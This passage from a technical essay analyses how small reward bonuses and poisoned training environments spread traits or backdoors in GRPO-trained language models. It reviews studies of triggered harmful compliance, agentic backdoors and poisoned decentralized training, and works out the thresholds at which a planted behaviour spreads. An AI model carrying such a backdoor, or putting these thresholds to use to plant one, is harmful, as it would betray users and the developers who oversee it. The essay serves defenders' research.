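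For a defender, the important point is that rewards can have low variance and still contain a clear signal. When rewards are nearly equal, the small differences between them are mostly luck in a noisy environment, but with an exact verifier they can clearly reflect the bonus. Adding noise to the rewards would weaken the bonus's effect, but noise large enough to hide the bonus in every setting would also slow learning of the task.

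### Where the KL penalty stops the climb

A KL penalty does not need to hide the bonus to contain it, because it pulls harder the further the phrase has spread. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give the policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty for a single prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A passing program with the phrase earns $b$ more than one without it. The odds of the phrase among passing programs therefore stop growing once they have increased by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. With a bonus of 0.05 and a KL weight of 0.01, that factor is 148, and a starting rate of 1% becomes 60%. With a weight of 0.05, the factor is 2.7, and the rate stops at 2.7%. The bonus needed to reach a given rate is $\beta$ times the required increase in log-odds. Going from 1% to 90%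 requires an increase of 6.79, so at the weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the bonus would have to be 0.27.

This assumes that the trainer applies the penalty exactly. Most GRPO code estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens and differentiates that estimate directly. Yao and colleagues show that this omits part of the gradient, the effect of a token's probability on which penalties the model incurs. Suppose a single token determines whether the model writes the phrase, as is nearly true for the word "measure". In the one-logit model, the exact penalty pulls the logit back by $\beta\,q(1-q)(z-z_0)$, where $z_0$ is the starting logit, while the version in most code pulls it back by only $\beta(q-q_0)$. Setting each pull equal to the push $b\,q(1-q)$ gives the rate at which the phrase stops becoming more common.

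| KL weight $\beta$ | Trait rate at which the climb stops, exact penalty | Same, penalty as usually coded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 3.4% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 80% |

(Bonus 0.05, starting rate 1%, every program passes, no division by the standard deviation.)

With the usual code, the phrase stays rare only if the KL weight $\beta$ is well above the bonus $b$. When $\beta$ is well below $b$, the phrase's probability stops rising near $1-\beta/b$.

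### Why the division defeats the penalty

GRPO's division magnifies the reward but not the penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO settles with pass-or-fail rewards when each round of training finds the best policy for the current advantages. For a prompt with starting pass rate $p_0$, the pass rate $p$ settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right),$$

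leaving out the small constant in the denominator. The proof covers rewards of 0 and 1, but a bonus in an all-correct group produces the same advantages. The trait rate should therefore follow the same equation with $q$ in place of $p$, whatever the size of the bonus.

The exponent is smallest at a trait rate of 50%, where it equals $2/\beta$. At a KL weight of 0.04 it is therefore at least 50, which multiplies the odds by more than $10^{21}$. If the trait starts at a rate of 1%, holding it at 50% requires a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.011 for a bonus of 0.05 without the division. Below a weight of about 0.4, the equation's only solution is a trait rate near 100%. With the penalty as usually coded, the trait rate at a weight of 0.04 settles at about 99.8%.

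Groups that include failures keep some of the protection. If 60% of the programs in every group pass, the division roughly doubles the bonus, from 0.05 to 0.10. At a KL weight of 0.04 and with an exact penalty, the phrase would then level off at about 11% of passing programs, compared with 3.4% without the division. The protection shrinks as the pass rate rises and more groups become all-correct. In experiments on decentralized GRPO, where several parties contribute answers to the same run, KL weights of 0.01 and 0.1 also gave little protection.

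Mroueh's own run shows that the equation gives the success rate that training eventually reaches, but not how long it takes to get there. He trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math with a KL weight of 0.1. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. On some prompts it quickly reached 100%, as the equation predicts for nearly every prompt the model can sometimes solve, while on others it swung up and down. It hardly changed on prompts that the model never solved at the start, as the sampling condition implies.

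Some evidence also suggests that this kind of calculation carries over to real models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* computed where GRPO should settle when a bonus rewards variety among the answers in a group. The division moved the most favored answer's share by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift varied irregularly with group size. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two of these settings, and its shares were 0.695 and 0.717, compared with predictions of 0.686 and 0.713.

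An obvious fix is to subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before the division, so that the division magnifies the penalty along with the bonus. In an all-correct group, answers with the phrase would then lose their advantage once the phrase's log-odds had risen by $b/\beta$, as in training without the division. Yao and colleagues tried this in ordinary math training with three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed. They attribute this to the penalty changing the group's mean and standard deviation, which distorts the training signal from the reward. In an all-correct group without a bonus, the rewards would differ only by the penalty, and the division would turn those differences into full-size advantages.

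Raising the KL weight in the usual place has mixed effects on task performance. In the same experiments, the penalty raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on all six benchmarks and lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on all six. If the weight that helped was near the usual values, it would still be far too small to hold back a bonus in all-correct groups.

### Training on random rewards

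A link with correctness is not the only way for a trait to spread without a bonus. Random-reward training, in which each answer gets a score unrelated to its content, shows how much can change without any bonus. In the one-logit model, the noise in a single update of $N$ answers moves the logit by about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$ in either direction, and over $n$ updates the typical total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,q(1-q)}{N}}.$$

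With 1,024 answers per update, a trait that starts at 10% would typically end between 8% and 12% after 500 updates. With 128 answers per update, the range is 6% to 17%. This resembles genetic drift, where a trait that neither helps nor harms can still spread by chance in a small population.

Language models trained this way change much more than the formula predicts, and often in a consistent direction. Clay and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by Rulin Shao, in which random and even incorrect rewards raised the math scores of Qwen2.5-Math. Those rewards also made the model write code to solve problems more often, although they did not favor this trait.

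In their own experiments, Clay and colleagues gave each answer a random score between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when they trained it on 100 math problems. When they used 10,000 varied conversations instead, it barely improved on one math benchmark and got worse on another. When they trained OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 100 math problems, its score on grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. On 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed at around the same step. The damage was therefore concentrated on the kind of prompt used in training.

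Results also vary widely between runs of the same recipe. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic word problems with rewards decided by a coin toss. Twelve of the versions came from the middle stage of its training. After 500 updates, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across versions. The largest average gain came from only four of that version's eight runs, which rose from 13.5% accuracy to between 59% and 77.5%.

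Mao and colleagues also gave two versions of the model identical answers and identical random rewards, so luck in the rewards could not explain any difference between them. The later version gained 13.7 points on average on one set of answers and 4.5 on another, compared with 2.9 and 0.6 for the earlier one. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose as high as 68.5% when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23% without it. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on the model and on cues in the prompt.

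Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, random rewards should help and hurt any behavior equally on average. Shao's team suggested that probability-ratio clipping favors behavior that is already common, but later work cited by Mao and colleagues argues that clipping does not explain the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to answers that the model had memorized from benchmark problems in its earlier training. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model became more certain of the answers to one such benchmark and less certain of the text as a whole. A Llama model became less certain of both.

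Memorization convincingly explains the gains on that benchmark, but it cannot explain all the gains, since Mao and colleagues also found them on newly generated problems that no model could have memorized. Both papers trace the changes to something the model had already learned. A harmless phrase could spread for a similar reason if it appeared often in the model's earlier training, although these experiments mostly measured accuracy, not traits.

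A trait can become more common during training even if the environment doesn't reward it. A useful comparison is with runs that have the same starting model and prompts but random rewards, repeated with several seeds because single runs vary so much. This comparison is strict because random rewards give every group a full-size update, even groups where all answers pass and an ordinary verifier would produce no update. If a phrase spreads far more than it does in any of the random-reward runs, that is strong evidence of a bonus or of a link with correctness. A smaller rise is inconclusive, and the deletion test is the quickest way to settle it.

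## How many environments must carry the bonus

The calculations so far assume that every training prompt comes from the poisoned environment. A real run mixes environments from many sources, and perhaps one prompt in fifty would carry the bonus. What happens to the phrase then depends on whether it lowers the reward on the other forty-nine prompts or leaves it unchanged.

### Dilution slows the phrase but does not stop it

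Let $f$ be the poisoned share. Suppose that the clean environments pay the same for a program with or without "measure twice, cut once", and that a single logit sets the trait rate in all environments. Clean groups then push the logit up as often as down, so the only steady push comes from the poisoned groups. With Dr. GRPO, the average push is

$$f\,b\,q(1-q)\,\frac{G-1}{G},$$

which is positive for any share above zero. The phrase still ends up in nearly every program, but the climb takes $1/f$ times as long.

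| Poisoned share | Updates from 1% to 90%, Dr. GRPO | Updates from 1% to 90%, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,776 | 50 |
| 10% | 27,800 | 500 |
| 2% | 139,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.5% | 555,000 | 10,000 |

(Bonus 0.05, step size 1, groups of eight, every program passes.)

The trainer processes the same number of poisoned groups in every row. With 128 groups per update, that is about 6,400 for GRPO and 355,000 for Dr. GRPO. In this model, the outcome therefore depends on how many poisoned groups the trainer processes. The poisoned share only determines how many updates it takes to reach that number, and whether the run is long enough.

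Dilution also makes the bonus harder to distinguish from chance. When some programs fail, clean groups add noise to the update but no steady push. In the earlier example with a bonus of 0.1 and a pass rate of 60%, the total push matched the noise after about four updates. With a poisoned share $f$ of 2%, this takes $1/f^2$ = 2,500 times as long, or about 9,500 updates. Chance would then strongly influence when the phrase takes off, or whether it does so before the run ends.

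The Adam optimizer could offset some of the dilution, as it can offset a small bonus, so the $1/f$ slowdown in learning the phrase is closer to the most a defender could expect than to a safe estimate.

### The break-even cost

Now suppose that the phrase has a cost. In clean environments, a program with the phrase earns $c$ less on average than a program without it, perhaps because one environment penalizes length or another has a parser that sometimes fails on comments. The push becomes proportional to

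$$q(1-q)\,\big[f\,b - (1-f)\,c\big],$$

so the phrase spreads only if

$$f\,b > (1-f)\,c.$$

When 2% of environments carry a bonus of 0.05, the phrase raises average reward only if it loses less than about 0.001 per program in the clean environments. One extra failure per thousand programs there would roughly cancel the bonus. In general, the share $f$ of environments with the bonus must satisfy $f > c/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the bonus and $c$ is the average reward lost per program in the clean environments.

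| Cost elsewhere | Share needed, bonus 0.05 | Share needed, bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 9.1% |

The trait rate $q$ multiplies both sides of the condition, so it cancels. In this model, a phrase that can start spreading will therefore keep spreading, and a phrase below the break-even point will decline toward zero.

The calculation needs two corrections in practice. First, only passing programs receive the bonus, so with a pass rate $p$ the left side becomes $f\,b\,p$. At a pass rate of 60%, the tolerable penalty falls to 0.0006. Second, prompts on which the phrase cannot appear should be left out, because they neither reward nor penalize it. If coding makes up a tenth of a run and all the poisoned prompts are coding tasks, poisoning 2% of the run poisons 20% of the relevant prompts. Without the pass-rate correction, this raises the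 tolerable penalty to 0.0125, about twelve times the uncorrected value.

A code comment probably doesn't lower the pass rate in most environments, but a habit that changes how a program works might. A drop near 0.001 is hard to measure by comparing programs that contain the phrase with programs that don't. At a pass rate of 60%, detecting it at two standard errors takes about two million programs of each kind. The deletion test needs far fewer, because it scores the same program with and without the phrase.

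### How normalization shifts the balance

GRPO's division changes both sides of the comparison. Suppose the cost takes the form of extra failures. When nearly every program passes, a lone program with the phrase gets an advantage of +2.65 in a poisoned group of eight. In a clean group, a lone failure caused by the phrase gets −2.65. The bonus applies every time the phrase appears in a passing program, whereas the failure happens only with probability $c$. For a rare phrase, the condition becomes

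$$f > (1-f)\,c,$$

which is the earlier condition with the bonus replaced by a full point.

| Pass rate | Tolerable drop in pass rate, Dr. GRPO | Tolerable drop in pass rate, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 points | 0.10 points |
| 90% | 0.09 points | 1.0 points |
| Near 100% | 0.10 points | 2.0 points |

(Poisoned share 2%, bonus 0.05, trait rate 1%, groups of eight. The drop is in percentage points, in clean environments.)

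So with GRPO and a model that has mastered its tasks, the phrase could cause twenty times as many failures elsewhere and still spread. As the phrase becomes more common, its margin narrows to about 1.4 points at a trait rate of 50%.

If clean environments instead took a fixed 0.001 off every passing program with the phrase, normalization would magnify that deduction to full size in all-correct groups, just as it does the bonus. The deduction and the bonus would then carry equal weight per group. Normalization would thus protect the run, because the phrase would spread only if more than 50% of environments carried the bonus, however large the bonus was.

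Real deductions are seldom so precise. A length penalty, for example, applies to the whole answer. If the phrase adds five tokens and the lengths of correct programs have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the phrase lowers an answer's reward by only 0.025 standard deviations, whatever the weight of the penalty. At a trait rate of 1%, a 2% share of poisoned all-correct groups without a length penalty would push the phrase up about twice as hard as the clean groups pushed it down.

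Filtering can also change the poisoned share. In the earlier example, the DAPO filter on reward spread kept 57% of clean groups and 96% of poisoned ones. If 2% of the prompts were poisoned, that filter would raise the poisoned share of the batch to 3.3%.

### Count against percentage

The largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the data comes from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach it to write nonsense after a *trigger*, a specific string in the prompt. Larger models trained on proportionally more clean text.

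At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smallest models made little difference. The researchers measured the effect as the increase in the text's perplexity, or unpredictability, after the trigger. By the end of training, this increase was above 200 for all models given 250 or more documents, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

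They then varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5% while continuing to train a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time to make it switch from English to German after the trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more samples when many of them appeared in the same batch. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the number of successive updates that contain poisoned data. An optimizer such as Adam could produce that pattern, since doubling the poisoned gradient in one update doesn't double the resulting change to the model's weights.

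Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the amount of clean data barely affected how many poisoned examples it took to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They estimated from a fitted curve that an 80% success rate took about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000, though they caution that other equations could fit equally well. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained to switch languages, success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three set sizes.

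The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A count of 250 or 50 is therefore specific to a training recipe, even if it hardly depends on dataset size.

These experiments meet the condition under which the count should decide, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so gives the model no evidence about what should follow it. A phrase without a trigger is different. In supervised training, an example with the phrase raises its logit by $1-q$ and an example without it lowers the logit by $q$. The average push is

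$$f(1-q) - (1-f)\,q = f - q,$$

which is zero when the trait rate equals the share. A model that imitates data with the phrase in 2% of its programs learns to write the phrase 2% of the time, whatever the count. Reinforcement learning has no such resting point. With a bonus and no cost elsewhere, a share of 2% can eventually bring the trait rate close to 100%.

### A fixed number of items in reinforcement learning

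In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how the number and share of poisoned items matter in GRPO training. They added 200 poisoned items to sets of about 8,000 math problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science problems. They aimed to train a model that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt and five passes through the data.

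| Task | Poisoned share | Before training | Clean items only | Poisoned items only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.4% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| Code | 2.0% | 13.9% | 15.2% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Science | 1.5% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 65.6% | 66.8% |

(Attack success with the trigger present, averaged over the five models.)

Attack success rates for individual models rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. The abstract reports an average safety loss of 73%, which does not match the average rise of 55 percentage points in these results. An attack counts as successful if any of eight answers complies, so the rate for a single answer is lower. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35. Task accuracy was about the same as after clean training, so a developer who checked only benchmark scores would not have noticed the loss of safety.

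Guo and colleagues conclude that 200 items are enough regardless of dataset size. The three tasks are a weak test of this because the largest set is only 1.6 times the size of the smallest and each covers a different subject. Average success falls slightly as the sets grow, from 70.9% to 69.3% to 66.8%, but the different subjects could explain that as easily as dilution. The researchers also trained on mixtures at other scales and describe the results as largely similar.

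The runs on poisoned items alone are more informative. They used 200 poisoned items, the same number as the mixtures, where poisoned items made up only about 2% of the total. Success was no lower in the mixtures. Training on clean items alone changed the triggered behavior by less than two points, so the clean environments put almost no pressure on it in either direction. Under that condition, the number of poisoned items should matter more than their share.

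The paper's listed batch size of 256 complicates the comparison. If that counts prompts, five passes over 200 items would give only about five updates, compared with about 160 for the math mixture. In that case, either the poisoned-only runs used different settings, or very few updates were enough.

Whether 200 items are enough also depends on which items they are. Guo and colleagues selected theirs in two steps, and skipping either step while keeping the number of items the same lowered success by 16 to 50 points on three benchmarks. A defender therefore cannot assume that fewer than 200 items are safe or that 200 will have an effect. On these items, the model also got full reward with the unwanted behavior and none without it, which is a much stronger incentive than a bonus of 0.05 on answers that would have passed anyway.

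### Whole groups and parts of groups

The experiment closest to the phrase example used a harmless phrase, but the model did not discover it by sampling. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralized GRPO, in which several participants write answers, share them and train their own copies of a model on the pool. One of four participants was malicious and added the words "Hail to the Thief" to its correct answers to grade-school math problems. The other three trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. In each iteration, the pool held 12 answers to each of 32 prompts.

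The honest models wrote the phrase in nearly 100% of their answers within about 40 iterations, averaged over five runs. In other experiments, a false arithmetic fact appeared in about 90% of the relevant answers, and answers became more than twice as long. An unnecessary software library reached only a little over 50%, partly because the models could often solve the problem without it. The phrase had no such limit because it could go in any answer.

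The phrase earned no bonus. Rewards were 0 or 1, and the phrase spread because the reward for a correct answer reinforced everything in that answer. The contributed answers were correct, while the small models' own answers often failed. If honest answers passed 20% of the time, answers with the phrase would average 0.8 more reward. That is 16 times the lead a 0.05 bonus would give if every answer passed. The contributed answers also bypassed the sampling condition, because the honest models trained on the phrase before they had written it.

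That lead shrinks as the honest models improve. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the effect weakens when honest answers earn higher rewards. In their experiments, most of the behaviors took longer to appear in 3-billion-parameter models, which solved more of the problems. A bonus still distinguishes between answers when all of them pass, so its effect does not fade in this way.

The malicious share mattered much more in one training arrangement than in the other. In *horizontal* training, each participant writes some of the answers in every group, so its answers compete against other participants' answers. In *vertical* training, each participant chooses its own prompts and writes the whole group for them, so its answers compete only against each other.

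If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group come from the malicious participant and pass while the rest fail, the push toward those answers is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, the same quantity that determines GRPO's update size for pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of 12, it is 0.28 for one such answer, 0.43 for three and 0.50 for six. In the horizontal experiment, which used the phrase, the attack failed when the malicious share was very low. In the vertical experiment, which used the false arithmetic fact, reducing the malicious share had little effect. The two experiments differed in behavior as well as arrangement, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

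A poisoned environment is more like the vertical arrangement, because its verifier scores every answer in its groups. Clean prompts can dilute its effect on the batch, but they add no competing answers to those groups. The vertical results therefore fit the prediction that a small poisoned share slows the behavior's spread without reversing it.

Blagoev and colleagues tested the KL penalty in the horizontal phrase experiment, with weights of 0.01 and 0.1. Neither weight gave much protection, as the earlier calculation for GRPO predicts, and the penalty slowed ordinary learning.

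The analogy with a poisoned environment fails for one of their defenses, in which honest participants rejected any answer containing a token outside the 50 most likely under their own model. This check stopped the phrase and the unnecessary library, but not the false arithmetic fact or the longer answers. In a poisoned environment, the model writes every answer itself, so the check would reject nothing.

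### Whether later training removes the behavior

Researchers worried about poisoned rewards before RLVR became common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against that model. Rando and Tramèr (2024) showed that altered preference data could make a policy give harmful answers when a trigger was present. *RLHFPoison* (2024) used altered preferences to make triggered answers much longer, an early case of a reward changing a trait unrelated to correctness.

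When preference data is poisoned, the reward model must first learn the altered preference, and the policy must then learn it from the reward model. When Guo and colleagues compared methods, altering 5% of the preference data had the weakest effect. Supervised fine-tuning was the most efficient, needing only about 50 examples to match the 200 items used in RLVR. A poisoned verifier needs no trained reward model, because its program applies the bonus exactly every time.

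*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of poisoning one stage of training when a later stage is clean. The researchers first fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that showed the model refusing harmful requests. Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Souly and colleagues found a similar number for fine-tuning.

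Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to almost zero at every model size, both with reinforcement learning using a reward model and with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. But the behavior had not disappeared completely, and a small amount of poison in the preference data brought it back. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, altering up to 4% of the refusals and none of the preference pairs gave 0% success after DPO. Altering 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and altering 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%.

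The contrast was sharper with a reward model. Altering 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect alone, but it restored the behavior in larger models also fine-tuned on poisoned data. Even the combination did not restore it in the smallest model. Checking one training stage at a time can therefore miss a behavior that two weak influences produce together.

Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO, but they argue that it is essentially robust to poisoned preference data because a rule-based verifier uses no preference labels. The argument holds for preference labels but does not cover altered training items or an altered verifier, and Guo and colleagues' results show that GRPO can learn from those.

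Clean later training does not always remove a behavior learned from poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer's command line. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, more than 200 times the number of tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, and kept all later training clean. When an ordinary-looking trigger was present, a 4-billion-parameter model issued an unwanted command in at least one of 32 attempts 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO.

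A rare-string trigger was much less effective, with a success rate of 10.5% after GRPO. Larger models retained the behavior better. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the success rate after GRPO was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Some effect remained in the largest model even when the poisoned share was 0.0005%.

The two studies may disagree because their clean stages opposed the planted behaviors to different degrees. Both stages used the same public collection of preferences about harmless answers. These preferences directly oppose answering harmful requests, the behavior Sanderson and colleagues had planted. They have little to do with commands issued on a computer, so the clean DPO stage in the other study put little pressure on those commands. In the break-even formula, the cost $c$ was large for Sanderson and colleagues and close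 to zero in the other study.

Souly and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that directly contradicted the planted behavior were enough to reduce its success below 30%. In Llama, unrelated clean fine-tuning also removed a behavior planted at the start, but bringing its success close to zero took about 100,000 examples. The models and behaviors differed, so the thousandfold difference is only suggestive. The Llama result also shows that unrelated training can slowly erode a behavior even when that behavior is never scored.

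Behaviors taught by reinforcement learning may be harder to remove than those taught by supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues applied a defense that fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples while keeping its internal signals consistent from layer to layer. Afterward, the attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time on a model poisoned through RLVR, compared with 23.5% on one poisoned through supervised fine-tuning. Both models had been poisoned with 200 examples.

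A later stage of ordinary coding tasks would probably do little to remove the phrase, because the tests ignore comments. To remove it, a developer would need a stage that scores the phrase.

### From these experiments to a small bonus

The published counts do not translate directly into a number of poisoned environments. A supervised example has the most effect when the phrase is rare, but a bonus has the least effect then, because the policy must sample the phrase to receive it. The table gives the number of updates each method takes in the one-logit model if every prompt is poisoned.

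| Starting trait rate | Supervised examples | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 50 | 2,800 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 3,800 | 229,000 |
| 0.0001% | 25 | 378,000 | 23 million |

(Updates to reach a trait rate of 90% at step size 1, bonus 0.05, groups of eight, every program passes.)

Starting from a ten-thousandth of the original rate barely changes the number of supervised updates, but it makes the climb under GRPO thousands of times longer. The answers that Blagoev and colleagues added share part of the advantage of supervised examples, because they contain the phrase whether or not the honest models would have written it. The finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can be enough is therefore evidence about dilution, and offers little evidence about how many environments a bonus would need.

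The studies suggest that keeping the share of environments with the bonus small does not by itself prevent a behavior from being learned. Clean data that never scores the behavior barely slowed it in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in the RLVR runs. The evidence on the size of the incentive is weaker, because most reward differences were a full point or came from the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Most of the studies also concern behaviors with a trigger, which seldom appears in clean data. A phrase that can appear in any program could come up on every coding prompt in the clean environments, so even a small penalty there could hold it back.

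A brief literature search found no experiment that varies both the poisoned share and the size of the bonus, so the break-even formula appears to be untested. Blagoev and colleagues varied the share but kept the rewards at 0 and 1. Wang's household-agent experiments varied the weight of a small reward, but the reward was present in every prompt.

A direct test would train one model on ordinary coding tasks and reward a harmless comment, varying the size of the bonus and the share of environments that give it, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. It could add a known penalty by making a clean environment reject a small fraction of the programs with the comment. With Dr. GRPO, a share of 2% with a bonus of 0.05 should behave like a share of 10% with a bonus of 0.01, as long as the clean environments don't penalize the comment. With GRPO on prompts that the model nearly always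 solves, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 should make almost no difference, while raising the share from 2% to 10% should make the comment spread about five times as fast.

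## Whether the behavior spreads beyond the environments that reward it

In the break-even formula, a single logit sets the trait rate on every prompt, but a real model can make the phrase likely on some prompts and unlikely on others. It might learn to write "measure twice, cut once" only on prompts that resemble those of the poisoned environment (*scoped* learning) or, because the same parameters produce every answer, in all its programs (*general* learning).

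### Shared and cue-specific learning

A *cue* is any feature of a prompt that marks the poisoned environment, such as a line in the system prompt or an unusual test framework. Suppose the logit of the phrase has a part $u$ that applies to every prompt and a part $v$ that applies only when the cue is present:

$$z = u + a\,v.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the model registers the cue, and it is 0 on prompts without the cue. If the bonus pushes the logit with strength $g$ on a poisoned prompt, a gradient step raises $u$ by $\eta g$ and $v$ by $\eta a g$. The logit therefore rises by $\eta g(1+a^2)$ on prompts with the cue and by $\eta g$ on all others. The fraction of the increase that carries over is

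$$k = \frac{1}{1+a^2}.$$

With a strong cue ($a=3$), a tenth of the increase carries over. With a faint one ($a=0.3$), 92% does.

| Carry-over $k$ | Trait rate elsewhere when it is 90% with the cue | Trait rate elsewhere when it is 99% with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 9% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |

(Starting rate 1% everywhere, no penalty for the phrase in other environments.)

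The two columns differ a lot, so training that continues after the phrase is common in the poisoned environment can still spread it elsewhere.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use a similar factor $k$ for how much of a trait learned under one prompt transfers to another. They expect $k$ to lie between 0 and 1 in many settings, and they keep their training prompts simple so that good behavior transfers. By the same logic, a phrase should spread most when the poisoned prompts look like ordinary coding tasks. It should stay confined to the poisoned prompts when they look unusual, or when other environments penalize the phrase, which lowers $u$ without changing $v$.

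### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a small reward preference spreading in a production model involves a harmless trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

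The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

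The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

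OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, but mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion.

This is compatible with the heavy concentration in Nerdy responses, because a trait can be concentrated in one setting while also spreading in others. Suppose "goblin" appears in 0.8% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% without it. If training triples both rates, they become 2.4% and 0.03%. Most uses still come from answers with the prompt, but the log-odds rise by almost the same amount in both conditions, so $k$ is close to 1.

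OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy responses. OpenAI then added an instruction against the habit to GPT-5.5's Codex prompt.

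### How much the case proves

The audit is good evidence that a reward designed for one purpose favored a trait nobody had chosen. An audit needs at least 21 datasets to give 76.2%, which would be 16 of the 21. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, a count of 16 or more would occur about 1% of the time.

But the figure is the share of datasets in which the preference was positive, and OpenAI does not say how large the preference was. It could have been a hundredth of a point or half a point. OpenAI also doesn't name the training algorithm or say whether it normalized rewards within groups, so we can't use this case to test the earlier calculations about bonus size.

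The comparison also does not show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, a style the reward was meant to favor. The deletion test would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

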